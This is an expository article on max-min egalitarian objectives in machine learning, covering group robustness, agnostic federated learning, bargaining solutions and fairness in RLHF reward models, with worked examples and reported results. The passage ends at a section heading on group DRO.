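# Max-min egalitarian objectives in machine learning, from group robustness to MaxMin-RLHF

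## Maximizing the minimum: the rule and the choices it hides

Under a max-min objective in machine learning, a developer picks the model that does best for the group it serves worst. Ordinary training maximizes average performance over all the data. A group is a set of examples, devices or people, and its result is the average over its members. Since the late 2010s, researchers have applied max-min objectives to image and text classifiers, the choice of training text for language models, and federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model while their data stay where they are. They have also applied them to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fitting a chatbot to people's preferences. Philosophers and economists knew the rule earlier as a principle for dividing benefits among people.

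To apply the max-min rule, developers must first decide how to measure how well each group is doing, including the starting point and the unit. These choices determine which group counts as worst off, so two developers who follow the same rule can end up with very different models if they measure differently.

### What an average leaves out

A model has adjustable parameters, written $\theta$, and training is a search for good values of them. For every training example, a loss function returns a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimization, looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss over all $n$ examples:

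$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ its correct answer. Suppose the same examples are sorted into groups. The group loss $L_g(\theta)$ is the model's average loss on the data of group $g$, and $p_g$ is that group's share of the examples. The overall average loss is then $\sum_g p_g L_g(\theta)$. The shares act as weights, and they usually reflect how the data happened to arrive rather than anyone's choice. If a group supplies 1% of the examples, lowering its loss by one unit improves the average about as much as lowering every other group's loss by a hundredth of a unit.

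A model can therefore have good average accuracy and still do badly on a small group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network with standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images but 60.0% on its worst group. It classified nearly every training image correctly, even in the worst group, so the gap appeared only on new images. The gap barely affects the average because a group with 1.2% of the data and a 40% error rate lowers average accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

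Language models show similar gaps. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) reports that a range of models averaged 4.24% accuracy on the meanings of words from the dialect of Mainz, a German city, but 86.89% when defining English words in English. The groups here are kinds of input, but they can also be kinds of user. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers put short user biographies in front of multiple-choice questions. All three models answered less accurately when the biography suggested little education or weak English. Both results show how much an overall score can hide, but neither proves that averaging caused the gap, since scarce data alone could do it.

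The max-min rule replaces the average with the largest group loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta)$$

If a group's utility is the negative of its loss, minimizing the highest group loss means choosing the model whose worst-off group has the highest utility. This is why the objective is called max-min.

### The learner and the adversary

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, came to the rule from a practical doubt. Pooled training minimizes loss for one particular mixture of clients, the one in which each client counts in proportion to the examples it supplied. Why should the people who later use the model arrive in those proportions? A phone may contribute more data simply because it is often charging and online. They proposed to prepare for every mixture at once, which turns training into a game between two players. A learner picks the model. An adversary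 picks group weights $q_g$, non-negative numbers that sum to one, and tries to make the weighted loss as large as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

This is the max-min rule again. A weighted average can never exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight sits there. Suppose three groups have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Equal weights give the adversary about 0.53; putting everything on the third group gives 0.9, and no other choice does better. Sagawa and colleagues make the point in the language of linear programming: the weighted loss is linear in the weights, so its maximum lies at a corner of the set of allowed weights, and every corner is a single group. (If two groups tie for worst, the adversary can split the weight between them in any way.)

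In a hypothetical example, a model has a fixed capacity, with a share $t$ going to one group and the rest to another. The first group's utility is $10t$ and the second's is $4(1-t)$. Maximizing the average gives the first group all the capacity ($t = 1$), because each unit raises its utility more, and leaves the second with zero utility. The max-min rule instead raises the lower utility until the two are equal. Setting $10t = 4(1-t)$ gives $t = 2/7$, and both groups end at $20/7$, or about 2.86.

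The corner argument gives the adversary's best reply to a fixed model, not the weights at which the game settles. If the adversary jumped to a corner after every move of the learner, training would never settle. At $t = 1/2$ the utilities are 5 and 2, so all weight goes to the second group and the learner moves to $t = 0$. The first group's utility is then zero, so all weight goes to that group and the learner moves to $t = 1$. Suppose instead that the adversary has to commit first. With weight $q$ on the first group, the learner's best weighted total is the larger of $10q$ and $4(1-q)$, which the adversary minimizes at $q = 2/7$. The weights are then 2/7 and 5/7, and the total is again $20/7$. Jumping between corners never reaches these weights, so practical algorithms shift weight towards the worse-off groups in small steps.

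### Rawls, Sen and the comparison of levels

In moral philosophy the rule goes back to John Rawls's difference principle of 1971, on which inequalities are just only if they work to the advantage of the least well off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* treats max-min as one version of that principle, but notes that Rawls himself endorsed leximin, which breaks ties at the bottom by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. It also notes that Rawls compared people by their primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, which anyone has reason to want, and not by their welfare. It is easier to defend the claim that one person has less income than another than the claim that one person is less satisfied. A developer who compares groups by their losses is not comparing primary goods, and so needs some other defence of the comparison.

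The economist Amartya Sen worked out what the comparison involves. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method can turn people's separate rankings of the options into one social ranking while meeting a short list of modest conditions. Sen replaced the rankings with numbers for each person's welfare under each option, and asked which statements about those numbers are meaningful. A level comparison states that one person is at least as well off under one option as another person is under another. A unit comparison states how large one person's gain is relative to another's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Arrow's result still holds for numbers if nothing connects one person's scale with another's. If either kind of comparison between people is allowed, some rules do meet the conditions.

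Max-min requires only that levels be comparable across groups. Applying the same increasing function to every group's loss, such as a square or a logarithm, changes neither which group is worst off nor which model is chosen. Maximizing the sum of utilities, as ordinary training does in weighted form, requires comparable units. Adding a different constant to each person's utility doesn't change which option has the largest sum, but multiplying only one person's utility by five can.

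So some changes that alter which allocation maximizes the sum leave the max-min allocation the same, but the reverse also happens. Adding 4 to the first group's utility in the capacity example makes it $10t + 4$ without changing what either group gains from capacity. The second group, at $4(1-t)$, is now worse off for every positive $t$, so max-min gives it all the capacity by setting $t = 0$.

### Bargaining and the disagreement point

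Bargaining theory has a remedy for the added constant. A bargaining problem, as John Nash formulated it in 1950, has two parts: the set of utility combinations the parties could agree on, and the disagreement point, which is the utility each party gets if they agree on nothing. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a country negotiating with the European Union over the tariff it will charge on EU goods while it joins. If the talks fail, the country stays out and the old tariff stays in force.

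The economist Ehud Kalai proposed to compare gains from that point. The egalitarian solution of Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, here called the equal-gains rule, applies max-min to the differences:

$$\max_{u} \; \min_i \; (u_i - d_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is party $i$'s utility under an agreement and $d_i$ is its utility at the disagreement point. Adding 4 to the first group's utility no longer changes the result, because it also adds 4 to that group's disagreement utility and the two cancel. The gains over the disagreement point $(4, 0)$ are again $10t$ and $4(1-t)$, so the rule again selects $t = 2/7$. Max-min on utility levels is the special case in which every party has the same disagreement utility.

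The result still depends on the units in which payoffs are measured. In one version of the tariff example, the EU's payoff is $1-t$ and the candidate's is $t$, where $t$ is now the tariff rate, and disagreement gives both zero. Equal gains lead to a tariff of 1/2. Doubling the EU's payoff to $2(1-t)$ doesn't change its preferences, but it raises the equal-gains tariff to 2/3, which is worse for the EU. Kıbrıs concludes that the rule treats payoffs as comparable between the parties, and so as more than a record of what each prefers.

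Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky had already offered a rule without this feature in 1975. It divides each party's gain by the largest gain that party could get from any agreement that leaves nobody below the disagreement point:

$$\max_{u} \; \min_i \; \frac{u_i - d_i}{u_i^{\max} - d_i}$$

Changing the unit scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the fraction stays the same. In the capacity example, the largest possible gains are 10 and 4, the fractions are $t$ and $1-t$, and the rule gives $t = 1/2$, with utilities of 5 and 2. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) trains models on this fraction, with group losses in place of payoffs.

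The table gives the share $t$ that each rule assigns to the first group, with the original utilities and after two changes to how that group's utility is measured. Both changes also apply to the disagreement point.

| Rule | Utilities $10t$ and $4(1-t)$ | First utility plus 4 | First utility divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Max-min on levels | 2/7 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Equal gains | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/3 |
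| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Although the last row seems to favor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, that solution can make a group worse off when a new option becomes available, even if nobody chooses it. Suppose a new specialist model gives the first group 20 and the second group nothing, and the developer cannot blend it with the others. Nobody would choose this model under any of the max-min rules. But it doubles the first group's largest possible gain, so the first group's fraction falls to $t/2$, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice moves from $t = 1/2$ to $t = 2/3$. The second group's gain drops from 2 to about 1.33. The equal-gains choice stays at $t = 2/7$. Kıbrıs gives the general result that no party ever loses under the equal-gains rule when the set of possible agreements grows, a property the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lacks.

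Which of the two is better depends on whether utilities can be compared across parties. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a split within bargaining theory on this question. On one view, a utility only records one party's preferences, so there is no reason to equate two parties' utilities. On the other, utilities measure something with a common scale, such as willingness to pay, and equal gains are a natural idea of fairness. Some applications have such a scale. For example, *Fairly Wired* (2025) applies the max-min rule to scarce electricity and measures each household's utility by how long it has power, which has an obvious zero and the same unit for everyone. Losses on text and reward model scores are much harder to compare across parties.

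The disagreement point is also harder to find in machine learning than in a negotiation. If the candidate country walks away from the talks, it gets the old tariff, but training has no such exit for a group of images or a minority among annotators. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which compares bargaining solutions with methods for training several agents, calls the disagreement point a fallback that the designer must specify but usually leaves implicit. Even when it is implicit, it affects the result, as the second column of numbers in the table shows.

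### Learning from human comparisons

In RLHF the parties are people who disagree about what a language model should write. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, outline the standard method. Annotators see a prompt $x$ with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a function $r$ that gives every response a score, on the assumption that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other. The usual form of that assumption is the Bradley–Terry formula:

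$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Fitting consists of finding the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable. In the last step the developers train the language model, or policy, $\pi$, to earn high scores while they penalize it for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the fixed model from which this training starts:

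$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's response probabilities have drifted from the reference model's, and $c$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could learn to produce odd responses that the reward model overrates.

Fitting one reward model for everybody again averages over people. Halpern and colleagues point out that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. With unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model, the fitted scores rank each response by the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. If nine in ten annotators share a taste, that chance mostly reflects their taste. A max-min version would give each group its own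 reward model and raise the lowest group's average reward. However, the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the comparisons do not determine where each group's zero lies.

### Four questions for any max-min objective

Each group's loss is an average over its members, so a max-min objective is egalitarian between groups but not within them. A badly served minority inside a large group has little effect on that average, so the objective can neglect it just as ordinary training does. Dividing the data into smaller groups separates out such minorities, but in the limit every example is its own group, and one mislabelled photograph can determine which model is chosen. When there are very many clients, Mohri and colleagues suggest using clusters of clients as the groups instead of single clients.

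Comparing losses across groups requires choosing a zero point. Raw loss puts zero at perfect prediction, so a group with noisy data will look badly off under any model. One alternative is excess loss, the group's loss minus that of a fixed reference model on the same data. Another is regret, the group's loss minus the lowest loss that any model of the same class could achieve on that group. These two measures can favor different groups. In the capacity example, the best possible utilities are 10 and 4, so the shortfalls are $10(1-t)$ and $4t$. Minimizing the larger shortfall gives $t = 5/7$, whereas equalizing gains gave $t = 2/7$.

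Comparing rewards across groups requires a common unit. If one group's reward model happens to spread its scores over a range five times as wide as another's, a one-point gain does not mean the same thing for both. Dividing each group's scores by their range removes this difference, but if the first group really does care five times as much, it also removes that information.

Max-min training can lead to domination, where one group holds nearly all the weight although training can do little more for it. Suppose we add 6 to the first group's utility in the capacity example, instead of the earlier 4. At $t = 0$ the utilities are 6 and 4. The second group already has all the capacity and cannot improve further, but it is still the worst off, so the adversary keeps all the weight on it and the first group gets nothing from training. Measuring utility from a different zero would fix this example,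 since equalizing gains from $(6, 0)$ gives $t = 2/7$ again. Other remedies cap the weights or slow their growth without changing the zero, but they weaken the guarantee for the worst-off group.

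## Agnostic federated learning: protecting the worst-served client

In federated learning, a server coordinates training across clients that hold the data, which can be a handful of hospitals or millions of phones. In each round of the usual algorithm, Federated Averaging (FedAvg), the server sends the current model to a sample of clients. Each client trains it for a few steps on its own data and sends back the changed parameters. The server then averages the results, usually giving more weight to clients with more examples, so FedAvg is meant to produce the model a developer would get by pooling all the data.

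If client $k$ holds $m_k$ of the $m$ examples, its data share is $p_k = m_k/m$. Mohri and colleagues object to pooling because these shares may not hold after the model is released. In their example, most of the training data come from expensive phones, 70% of whose owners are technical users. Most of the phones that will run the model are cheaper, and only 5% of their owners are technical. Collecting more data from the expensive phones would only fit the model more closely to the wrong population.

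The agnostic loss leaves the population open. It is the model's loss under the least favorable mixture of clients in a set $\Lambda$ of mixtures that the developer thinks possible:

$$L_\Lambda(\theta) = \max_{q \in \Lambda} \; \sum_k q_k L_k(\theta)$$

The objective is ordinary training if $\Lambda$ contains only the data shares, and the max-min rule with clients as groups if $\Lambda$ contains every mixture. *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) accordingly classes FedAvg as utilitarian and agnostic federated learning (AFL) as egalitarian.

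Mohri and colleagues offer the objective both as protection against an unknown population and as a form of fairness. For fairness, the groups can be the values of a protected attribute such as gender. They call this "good-intent fairness" and say that it counters bias from the training procedure but not from the data. If employers underpaid the women in a salary dataset, a model that fits those women's salaries well will reproduce the underpayment.

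### The coin-flip client

To show that pooling can be costly even with unlimited data, Mohri and colleagues construct two clients with equal amounts of data. Every example has the same input and a label of 0 or 1. One client's label is always 1. The other client's labels are fair coin flips. Because the input never varies, a model amounts to a single number $a$, the probability it gives to label 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label:

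$$L_{\text{constant}} = -\log a, \qquad L_{\text{coin}} = -\tfrac12 \log a - \tfrac12 \log(1-a)$$

Three quarters of the pooled labels are 1, so pooled training gives $a = 3/4$ and leaves the coin-flip client with a loss of 0.837. For any $a$ above 1/2, the coin-flip client has the higher loss, and lowering $a$ towards 1/2 reduces it. At $a = 1/2$ both losses are $\log 2$, or 0.693, and lowering $a$ further raises both. The agnostic solution is therefore $a = 1/2$, which lowers the worst loss from its pooled value by $\log(2/\sqrt3)$, about 0.144.

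Regret gives a different picture. No model can bring the coin-flip client below 0.693, so at $a = 1/2$ its regret is zero. The constant client could have had a loss of zero, so its regret is 0.693. Setting the two regrets equal means solving

$$-\log a = -\tfrac12 \log a - \tfrac12 \log(1-a) - \log 2$$

which reduces to $a = 4(1-a)$, or $a = 4/5$, with a regret of 0.223 for each client.

| Model | $a$ | Loss, constant client | Loss, coin-flip client | Regret, constant client | Regret, coin-flip client |
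|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 3/4 | 0.288 | 0.837 | 0.288 | 0.144 |
| Agnostic | 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Equal regret | 4/5 | 0.223 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

Here the coin-flip client dominates the objective completely. If it has weight $q$, label 0 makes up $q/2$ of the mixture and the learner's best reply is $a = 1 - q/2$, so $a = 1/2$ is the best reply only when the coin-flip client holds all the weight ($q = 1$). Yet moving from the pooled to the agnostic model lowers that client's loss by only 0.144 and raises the constant client's by 0.405. This happens because AFL measures every client from zero loss, a level the coin-flip client cannot approach under any model.

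Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. A developer who will bear the actual loss in whatever population turns up, and who wants to limit the worst case, should choose 1/2, because every other model risks a loss above 0.693. The choice is hard to defend as a rule of fairness, because the constant client gives up an almost perfect model only to keep the coin-flip client's loss at its unavoidable minimum. Equalizing regret instead gives $a = 4/5$, which corresponds to a weight of 2/5 on the coin-flip client. This is less than that client's share of the data, so equalizing regret moves the model away from the pooled solution in the opposite direction from the choice of 1/2. Later methods develop this approach in general form.

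### Training the model and the weights

Nobody can solve the game by hand for realistic models, so Mohri and colleagues' algorithm, Stochastic-AFL, alternates small moves by the two players. It draws an example from every client, estimates the gradient of the weighted loss, and moves the model's parameters a small step against that gradient. It then adds each client's estimated loss, multiplied by a small step size, to that client's weight, and replaces the results with the nearest non-negative weights that sum to one. Suppose two clients have weights of 0.5 each, losses of 0.9 and 0.5, and a step size of 0.1. The weights first become 0.59 and 0.55. Subtracting 0.07 from each makes them sum to one again, giving 0.52 and 0.48.

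The algorithm returns the average of the models from all $T$ steps instead of the last model. Averaging dampens the oscillations that arise as the players respond to each other. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the expected agnostic loss of that average is within a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the best possible. Neural networks do not satisfy this condition, but Mohri and colleagues found that the method also worked on one.

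### What scarce data can support

A low training loss on a small client may be luck, and the adversary can put all the weight on exactly such a client. Mohri and colleagues quantify the danger. Let $L_q$ be the expected loss on new data from mixture $q$, and $\hat L_q$ the corresponding loss on the training data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model and every mixture in $\Lambda$ satisfy

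$$L_q(\theta) \le \hat L_q(\theta) + 2R_q + M\epsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{s(q)}{2m}\log\frac{N_\epsilon}{\delta}}, \qquad s(q) = \sum_k \frac{q_k^2}{p_k}$$

$M$ is the largest possible loss. $R_q$, the weighted Rademacher complexity, measures how easily models of this class can fit noise. $N_\epsilon$ is the number of mixtures needed so that every mixture in $\Lambda$ is within distance $\epsilon$ of at least one of them. The skewness $s(q)$, which is the new quantity, equals 1 when the weights match the data shares and grows as the two diverge.

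In the last term, $m$ examples with skewness $s$ count as only $m/s$ examples. In a census dataset with 413 people who hold doctorates and 32,148 who do not, weights equal to the data shares make use of all 32,561 examples. Equal weights on the two groups give a skewness of about 20, so the data count as about 1,630 examples. Putting all the weight on the doctorates gives a skewness of about 79, so the data count as 413 examples. When $\Lambda$ contains every mixture, the largest skewness is $m$ divided by the size of the smallest client.

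The skewness is one more than the chi-squared distance between the weights and the data shares, $\chi^2(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)^2/p_k$. Mohri and colleagues therefore charge the adversary for that distance, alongside the usual penalty on the size of the model's parameters:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \; \sum_k q_k L_k(\theta) + \gamma \|\theta\| - \mu\, \chi^2(q \,\|\, p)$$

For a fixed model, calculus gives the adversary's best weights, provided none of them comes out negative:

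$$q_k = p_k\left(1 + \frac{L_k - \bar L}{2\mu}\right), \qquad \bar L = \sum_j p_j L_j$$

A client with above-average loss gets more weight than its share of the data, but the increase is proportional to that share. One can also impose the limit directly by capping the skewness at some number $r$. No term of the sum can then exceed $r$, so no client's weight can exceed $\sqrt{r\,p_k}$. With $r = 4$, a client with 1% of the data can get at most 20% of the weight, while a client with 25% of the data can get all of it.

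The penalty thus protects against overfitting to small clients, but it also protects those clients less. It is a poor remedy when a client's loss is high because its data are noisy. In the coin-flip example, a penalty of $\mu = 0.128$ reduces the coin-flip client's weight from 1 to 3/4 and raises $a$ from 1/2 to 5/8. Larger penalties bring $a$ closer to the pooled value of 3/4, but none brings it to 4/5, where the regrets are equal.

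### Experiments with two and three domains

Mohri and colleagues tested the method on small problems. They use "domain" for a set of data that receives its own weight. The census data above come from the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The second problem was to train a language model for a keyboard that people use for both chatting and writing. The training data combined film dialogue with documents from the Penn Treebank, a collection of edited text. They evaluated the model by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower values are better.

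| Domain and measure | Pooled model | Agnostic model | Model trained on that domain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, doctorate (accuracy) | 69.6% | 71.5% | 73.6% |
| Adult, no doctorate (accuracy) | 82.2% | 80.2% | 82.3% |
| Documents (perplexity) | 97.0 | 86.3 | 84.0 |
| Conversation (perplexity) | 62.5 | 78.5 | 61.0 |

The worst-served domain improved in both problems. On the Adult data, the other group, which is almost 80 times as large, did about two percentage points worse. The last column allows a comparison with specialist models, which the agnostic objective does not take into account. On Adult, the agnostic model happens to fall about 2.1 points short of the specialist for each group, but on text the shortfalls are unequal. In terms of loss rather than perplexity, the pooled model was 0.14 worse than the specialist on documents and 0.02 worse on conversation, while the agnostic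 model was 0.03 and 0.25 worse, respectively. The largest shortfall grew, much as it does in the coin-flip example, because documents are the harder domain: the specialists' perplexities are 84.0 on documents and 61.0 on conversation.

In a third problem, a classifier had to distinguish shirts, pullovers and T-shirts in small images from the Fashion MNIST dataset, with each type of clothing as a domain. Accuracy on shirts, the hardest type, rose from 71.2% to 74.5%, and average accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.3%. Results for shirts varied by 6 to 8 points between runs, so the second gain is uncertain. Mohri and colleagues state that their method harms other groups only when doing so helps the worst-off group, which the max-min rule alone does not ensure.

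### When there are millions of clients

A phone may hold only a few hundred examples, and if every phone is its own domain, the bound depends on the smallest dataset. *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* adds that AFL can generalize badly when certain clients are the worst case, because a client's measured loss is only an average over the sample it holds. The client clusters that Mohri and colleagues recommend as domains should therefore be large and fairly uniform. An algorithm can group clients with similar data, or the developer can group them using outside knowledge, such as the users' native language or the app in which they type.

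Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to this setting in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*. They argue that protecting the domains also protects the clients, because if every client's data are a mixture of the domains, the worst client's loss cannot exceed the worst domain's. But this condition is hard to meet. The guarantee does not cover someone in Argentina whose writing differs from the Argentine average, because that person's data are not a mixture of regional averages.

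The original algorithm would also need hundreds of thousands of rounds of communication, too many for phones. Ro and colleagues let each selected client take many training steps per round, as in FedAvg. The client also reports its loss and number of examples in each domain, and a cryptographic protocol shows the server only the totals. The server then multiplies each domain's weight by an exponential function of its loss and rescales the weights to sum to one:

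$$q_d \leftarrow \frac{q_d\, e^{\gamma L_d}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{\gamma L_j}}$$

The extra communication is four numbers per domain for each client, which is negligible compared with the size of the model. A live test on Spanish phone keyboards included about 1.5 million clients and used regions as domains.

| Region | Perplexity, pooled | Perplexity, agnostic | Accuracy, pooled | Accuracy, agnostic |
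|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 56.0 | 53.4 | 11.9% | 12.3% |
| Other Latin American countries | 50.5 | 60.6 | 11.3% | 10.2% |
| United States | 44.2 | 52.2 | 10.5% | 9.6% |

Ro and colleagues present this as a success for Argentina, the hardest domain, where the agnostic model did even better than one trained on Argentine data alone (55.0). By the max-min rule it is a failure, because another region became the worst off and the highest perplexity rose from 56.0 to 60.6. An exact max-min solution could not have done worse than 56.0, at least on the data used to choose it, because the pooled model was available. The ranking of regions also depends on the measure. By the share of words that the pooled model predicted correctly, Argentina was the best-served region and the United States the worst.

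Two other tests turned out better. On posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, the perplexity of answers fell from 53.1 to 51.9, a slight improvement for the worst domain, but the perplexity of questions rose much more, from 43.4 to 52.7. On handwritten characters, accuracy rose from 82.6% to 85.7% for high-school writers and fell from 86.3% to 84.9% for census employees, so the lower of the two accuracies rose by 2.3 points.

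*A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning* (Sun and Wei, 2022) shows that when clients take many local steps of fixed size between rounds, the model and the adversary generally converge to the wrong point, because each client drifts towards the solution for its own data. The paper's algorithm corrects every local step by the difference between the local and the overall gradient. The proof requires an objective that is strongly convex in the model's parameters and strongly concave in the adversary's variables. The plain agnostic loss is linear in the weights, so it does not meet this condition, though a chi-squared penalty would supply the missing curvature in the weights.

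In a more recent version, *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) let the adversary shift each client's examples as well as choose the mixture, with a penalty that grows with the size of the shift. The developer can set a smaller penalty for clients with few examples, which amounts to assuming that their true loss may be worse than it looks. This is nearly the reverse of the chi-squared penalty that Mohri and colleagues use to hold back a client's weight when its data are scarce. The algorithm allows several local steps and can run with only some of the clients in each round.

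Liu and colleagues tested it on simulated demand in six markets. The most volatile market supplied 25 of the 1,000 training examples but made up 60% of the population after release. The mean squared error was 0.0352 for FedAvg, 0.0148 for AFL and 0.0136 for the new method, each with a standard deviation of about 0.002. Nearly all of the improvement came from protecting against an unknown mixture. When the mixture did not change after training, FedAvg had the lowest error.

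### A dial between the average and the minimum

Some developers want to help badly served clients without giving the worst one absolute priority. For them, Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, borrowed an idea from wireless networks, where operators trade total traffic against the service each user gets. Their q-fair federated learning raises each client's loss to a power:

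$$\min_\theta \; \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\, L_k(\theta)^{q+1}$$

The $q$ without a subscript is a number that the developer sets, unrelated to the adversary's weights $q_k$. Differentiating the objective gives client $k$'s gradient a weight of $p_k L_k^q$. Suppose two clients have equal amounts of data and one has three times the other's loss. At $q = 0$ their gradients get equal weight, as in ordinary training. At $q = 1$ the worse-off client's gradient gets 3 times as much weight, and at $q = 5$ it gets 243 times as much. As $q$ grows without limit, the objective approaches the max-min rule.

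Moderate values of $q$ helped the worst-served devices. On data from a network of vehicle sensors, $q = 5$ raised average accuracy among the worst tenth of devices from 43.0% to 69.9%, while the best tenth fell from 95.7% to 94.0% and the overall average barely changed. On sentiment in tweets, $q = 1$ raised the worst tenth's average from 15.9% to 23.0%. Li and colleagues used $q = 0.001$ on lines from Shakespeare's plays. The effect of a given $q$ therefore varies across datasets, and developers have to try several values.

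More surprisingly, q-fair training did better than AFL on the worst group. Accuracy for people with doctorates was 73.0% under AFL and 74.4% under the q-fair objective, and accuracy for shirts was 71.4% and 74.7%, respectively. An exact AFL solution has the smallest possible maximum training loss, so the difference must come from how well the algorithms optimize or how training loss translates into accuracy on new data. Li and colleagues also found that their method converged faster, and suspect that AFL's non-smooth objective slows it down.

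Changing $q$ does not move the zero point from which losses are measured, because a client's influence depends on its raw loss. In the coin-flip example, $q = 1$ gives $a \approx 0.67$, and higher values of $q$ bring $a$ closer to 1/2. As with the chi-squared penalty, every value of $q$ gives a model between the pooled and agnostic ones, and none reaches the point of equal regret.

### Training alone as the disagreement point

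Federated learning has a more natural disagreement point than most machine learning, because a client can refuse to join and train on its own data. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, compare clients by their loss gap, the loss of the shared model minus the lowest loss the client could reach alone. They point out that equal losses would require every client to do at least as badly as the client with the noisiest data does at its best. This happens to the constant client at $a = 1/2$.

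In bargaining terms, the loss gap can measure either a client's regret or its gain. With unlimited data, the model a client trains alone is the best one for it, so the gap is a regret and can never be negative. The constant client then has nothing to gain from joining, whatever the server does. With little data, the client's own model may do badly on new examples. If the shared model does better, the gap is negative, and its size is the client's gain over the disagreement point. Applying the equal-gains rule means minimizing the largest gap.

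Erraji and colleagues' algorithm, EAGLE, minimizes a related objective, the average loss plus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance of the gaps. They tested it on ten clients with very different samples of handwritten characters. The largest gap averaged 0.152 under AFL, 0.106 under FedAvg and 0.073 under EAGLE with $\lambda = 1$. These figures varied a good deal between runs, but their order fits the theory, since the client that gained least from joining did worse under AFL than under FedAvg.

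Penalizing variance rewards equality even when every client loses, a danger the equal-gains rule avoids. In EAGLE, a client whose gap is far enough below the average gets a negative weight, so training pushes its loss up. In a test with ambiguous handwritten digits, the largest gap at $\lambda = 0.3$ was −0.099, so every client gained from joining. At $\lambda = 5$ the gaps were much more equal, but they ranged from 0.249 to 0.434, and every client would have done better alone. The $\lambda = 0.3$ model is better under the equal-gains rule, even though its gaps were slightly more unequal than FedAvg's.

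Other work uses a client's option to leave differently. *Maximizing Global Model Appeal in Federated Learning* (2022) maximizes the share of clients whose own requirement the shared model meets, such as beating the model they could train alone. This suits a server that wants many participants, but it is not egalitarian, since a client far below its requirement counts no more than one that just misses it. *Joint Local Relational Augmentation and Global Nash Equilibrium for Federated Learning* (2023) treats each model update as a bargaining problem whose disagreement point is the current shared model, so the model stays as it is if bargaining fails. This fallback requires no extra computation, but it changes every round and does not show whether a client should have joined.

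The loss a client could reach by training alone is harder to measure. Erraji and colleagues have each client hold back part of its data, train its best model on the rest, and report the held-out loss. This estimate is unreliable for a client with few examples, which is often the one with the most to gain from joining. The server also has to trust the reports. Under EAGLE, a client that understates the loss it could reach alone widens its apparent gap and so receives more weight.

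## Group distributionally robust optimization: image and text classifiers with known groups

In federated learning the groups are the clients that already hold the data, whereas in group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) the developer defines the groups around a mistake that the model is likely to make. Sagawa and colleagues start from a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in most of the training data but has nothing to do with the right answer. In Waterbirds, their dataset of bird photographs, the pattern links the type of bird to the background. They cut the birds out of their original photographs, then pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto oceans and lakes and 95% of the landbirds onto forests, so a network can classify most of the training images from the background alone.

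Each combination of a label and a misleading attribute forms a group, so Waterbirds has four. *ExMap* (2024), a later work that uses the same 4,795 training images, lists the sizes:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Sagawa and colleagues built groups in the same way for two larger datasets. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognize blond hair, the misleading attribute is gender, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men. MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Words such as "never" in the second sentence often go with contradiction, so the smallest group is the 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence contains such a word but is implied by the first.

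The correct label partly defines the group, so nobody can assign a new photograph to its group without knowing which bird it shows. The training procedure uses the group labels, but the model never receives them as input. The objective is the same as in agnostic federated learning, with these groups in place of clients and every mixture allowed. The main difference is that the models are large enough to fit every training example.

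### Raising the weights gradually

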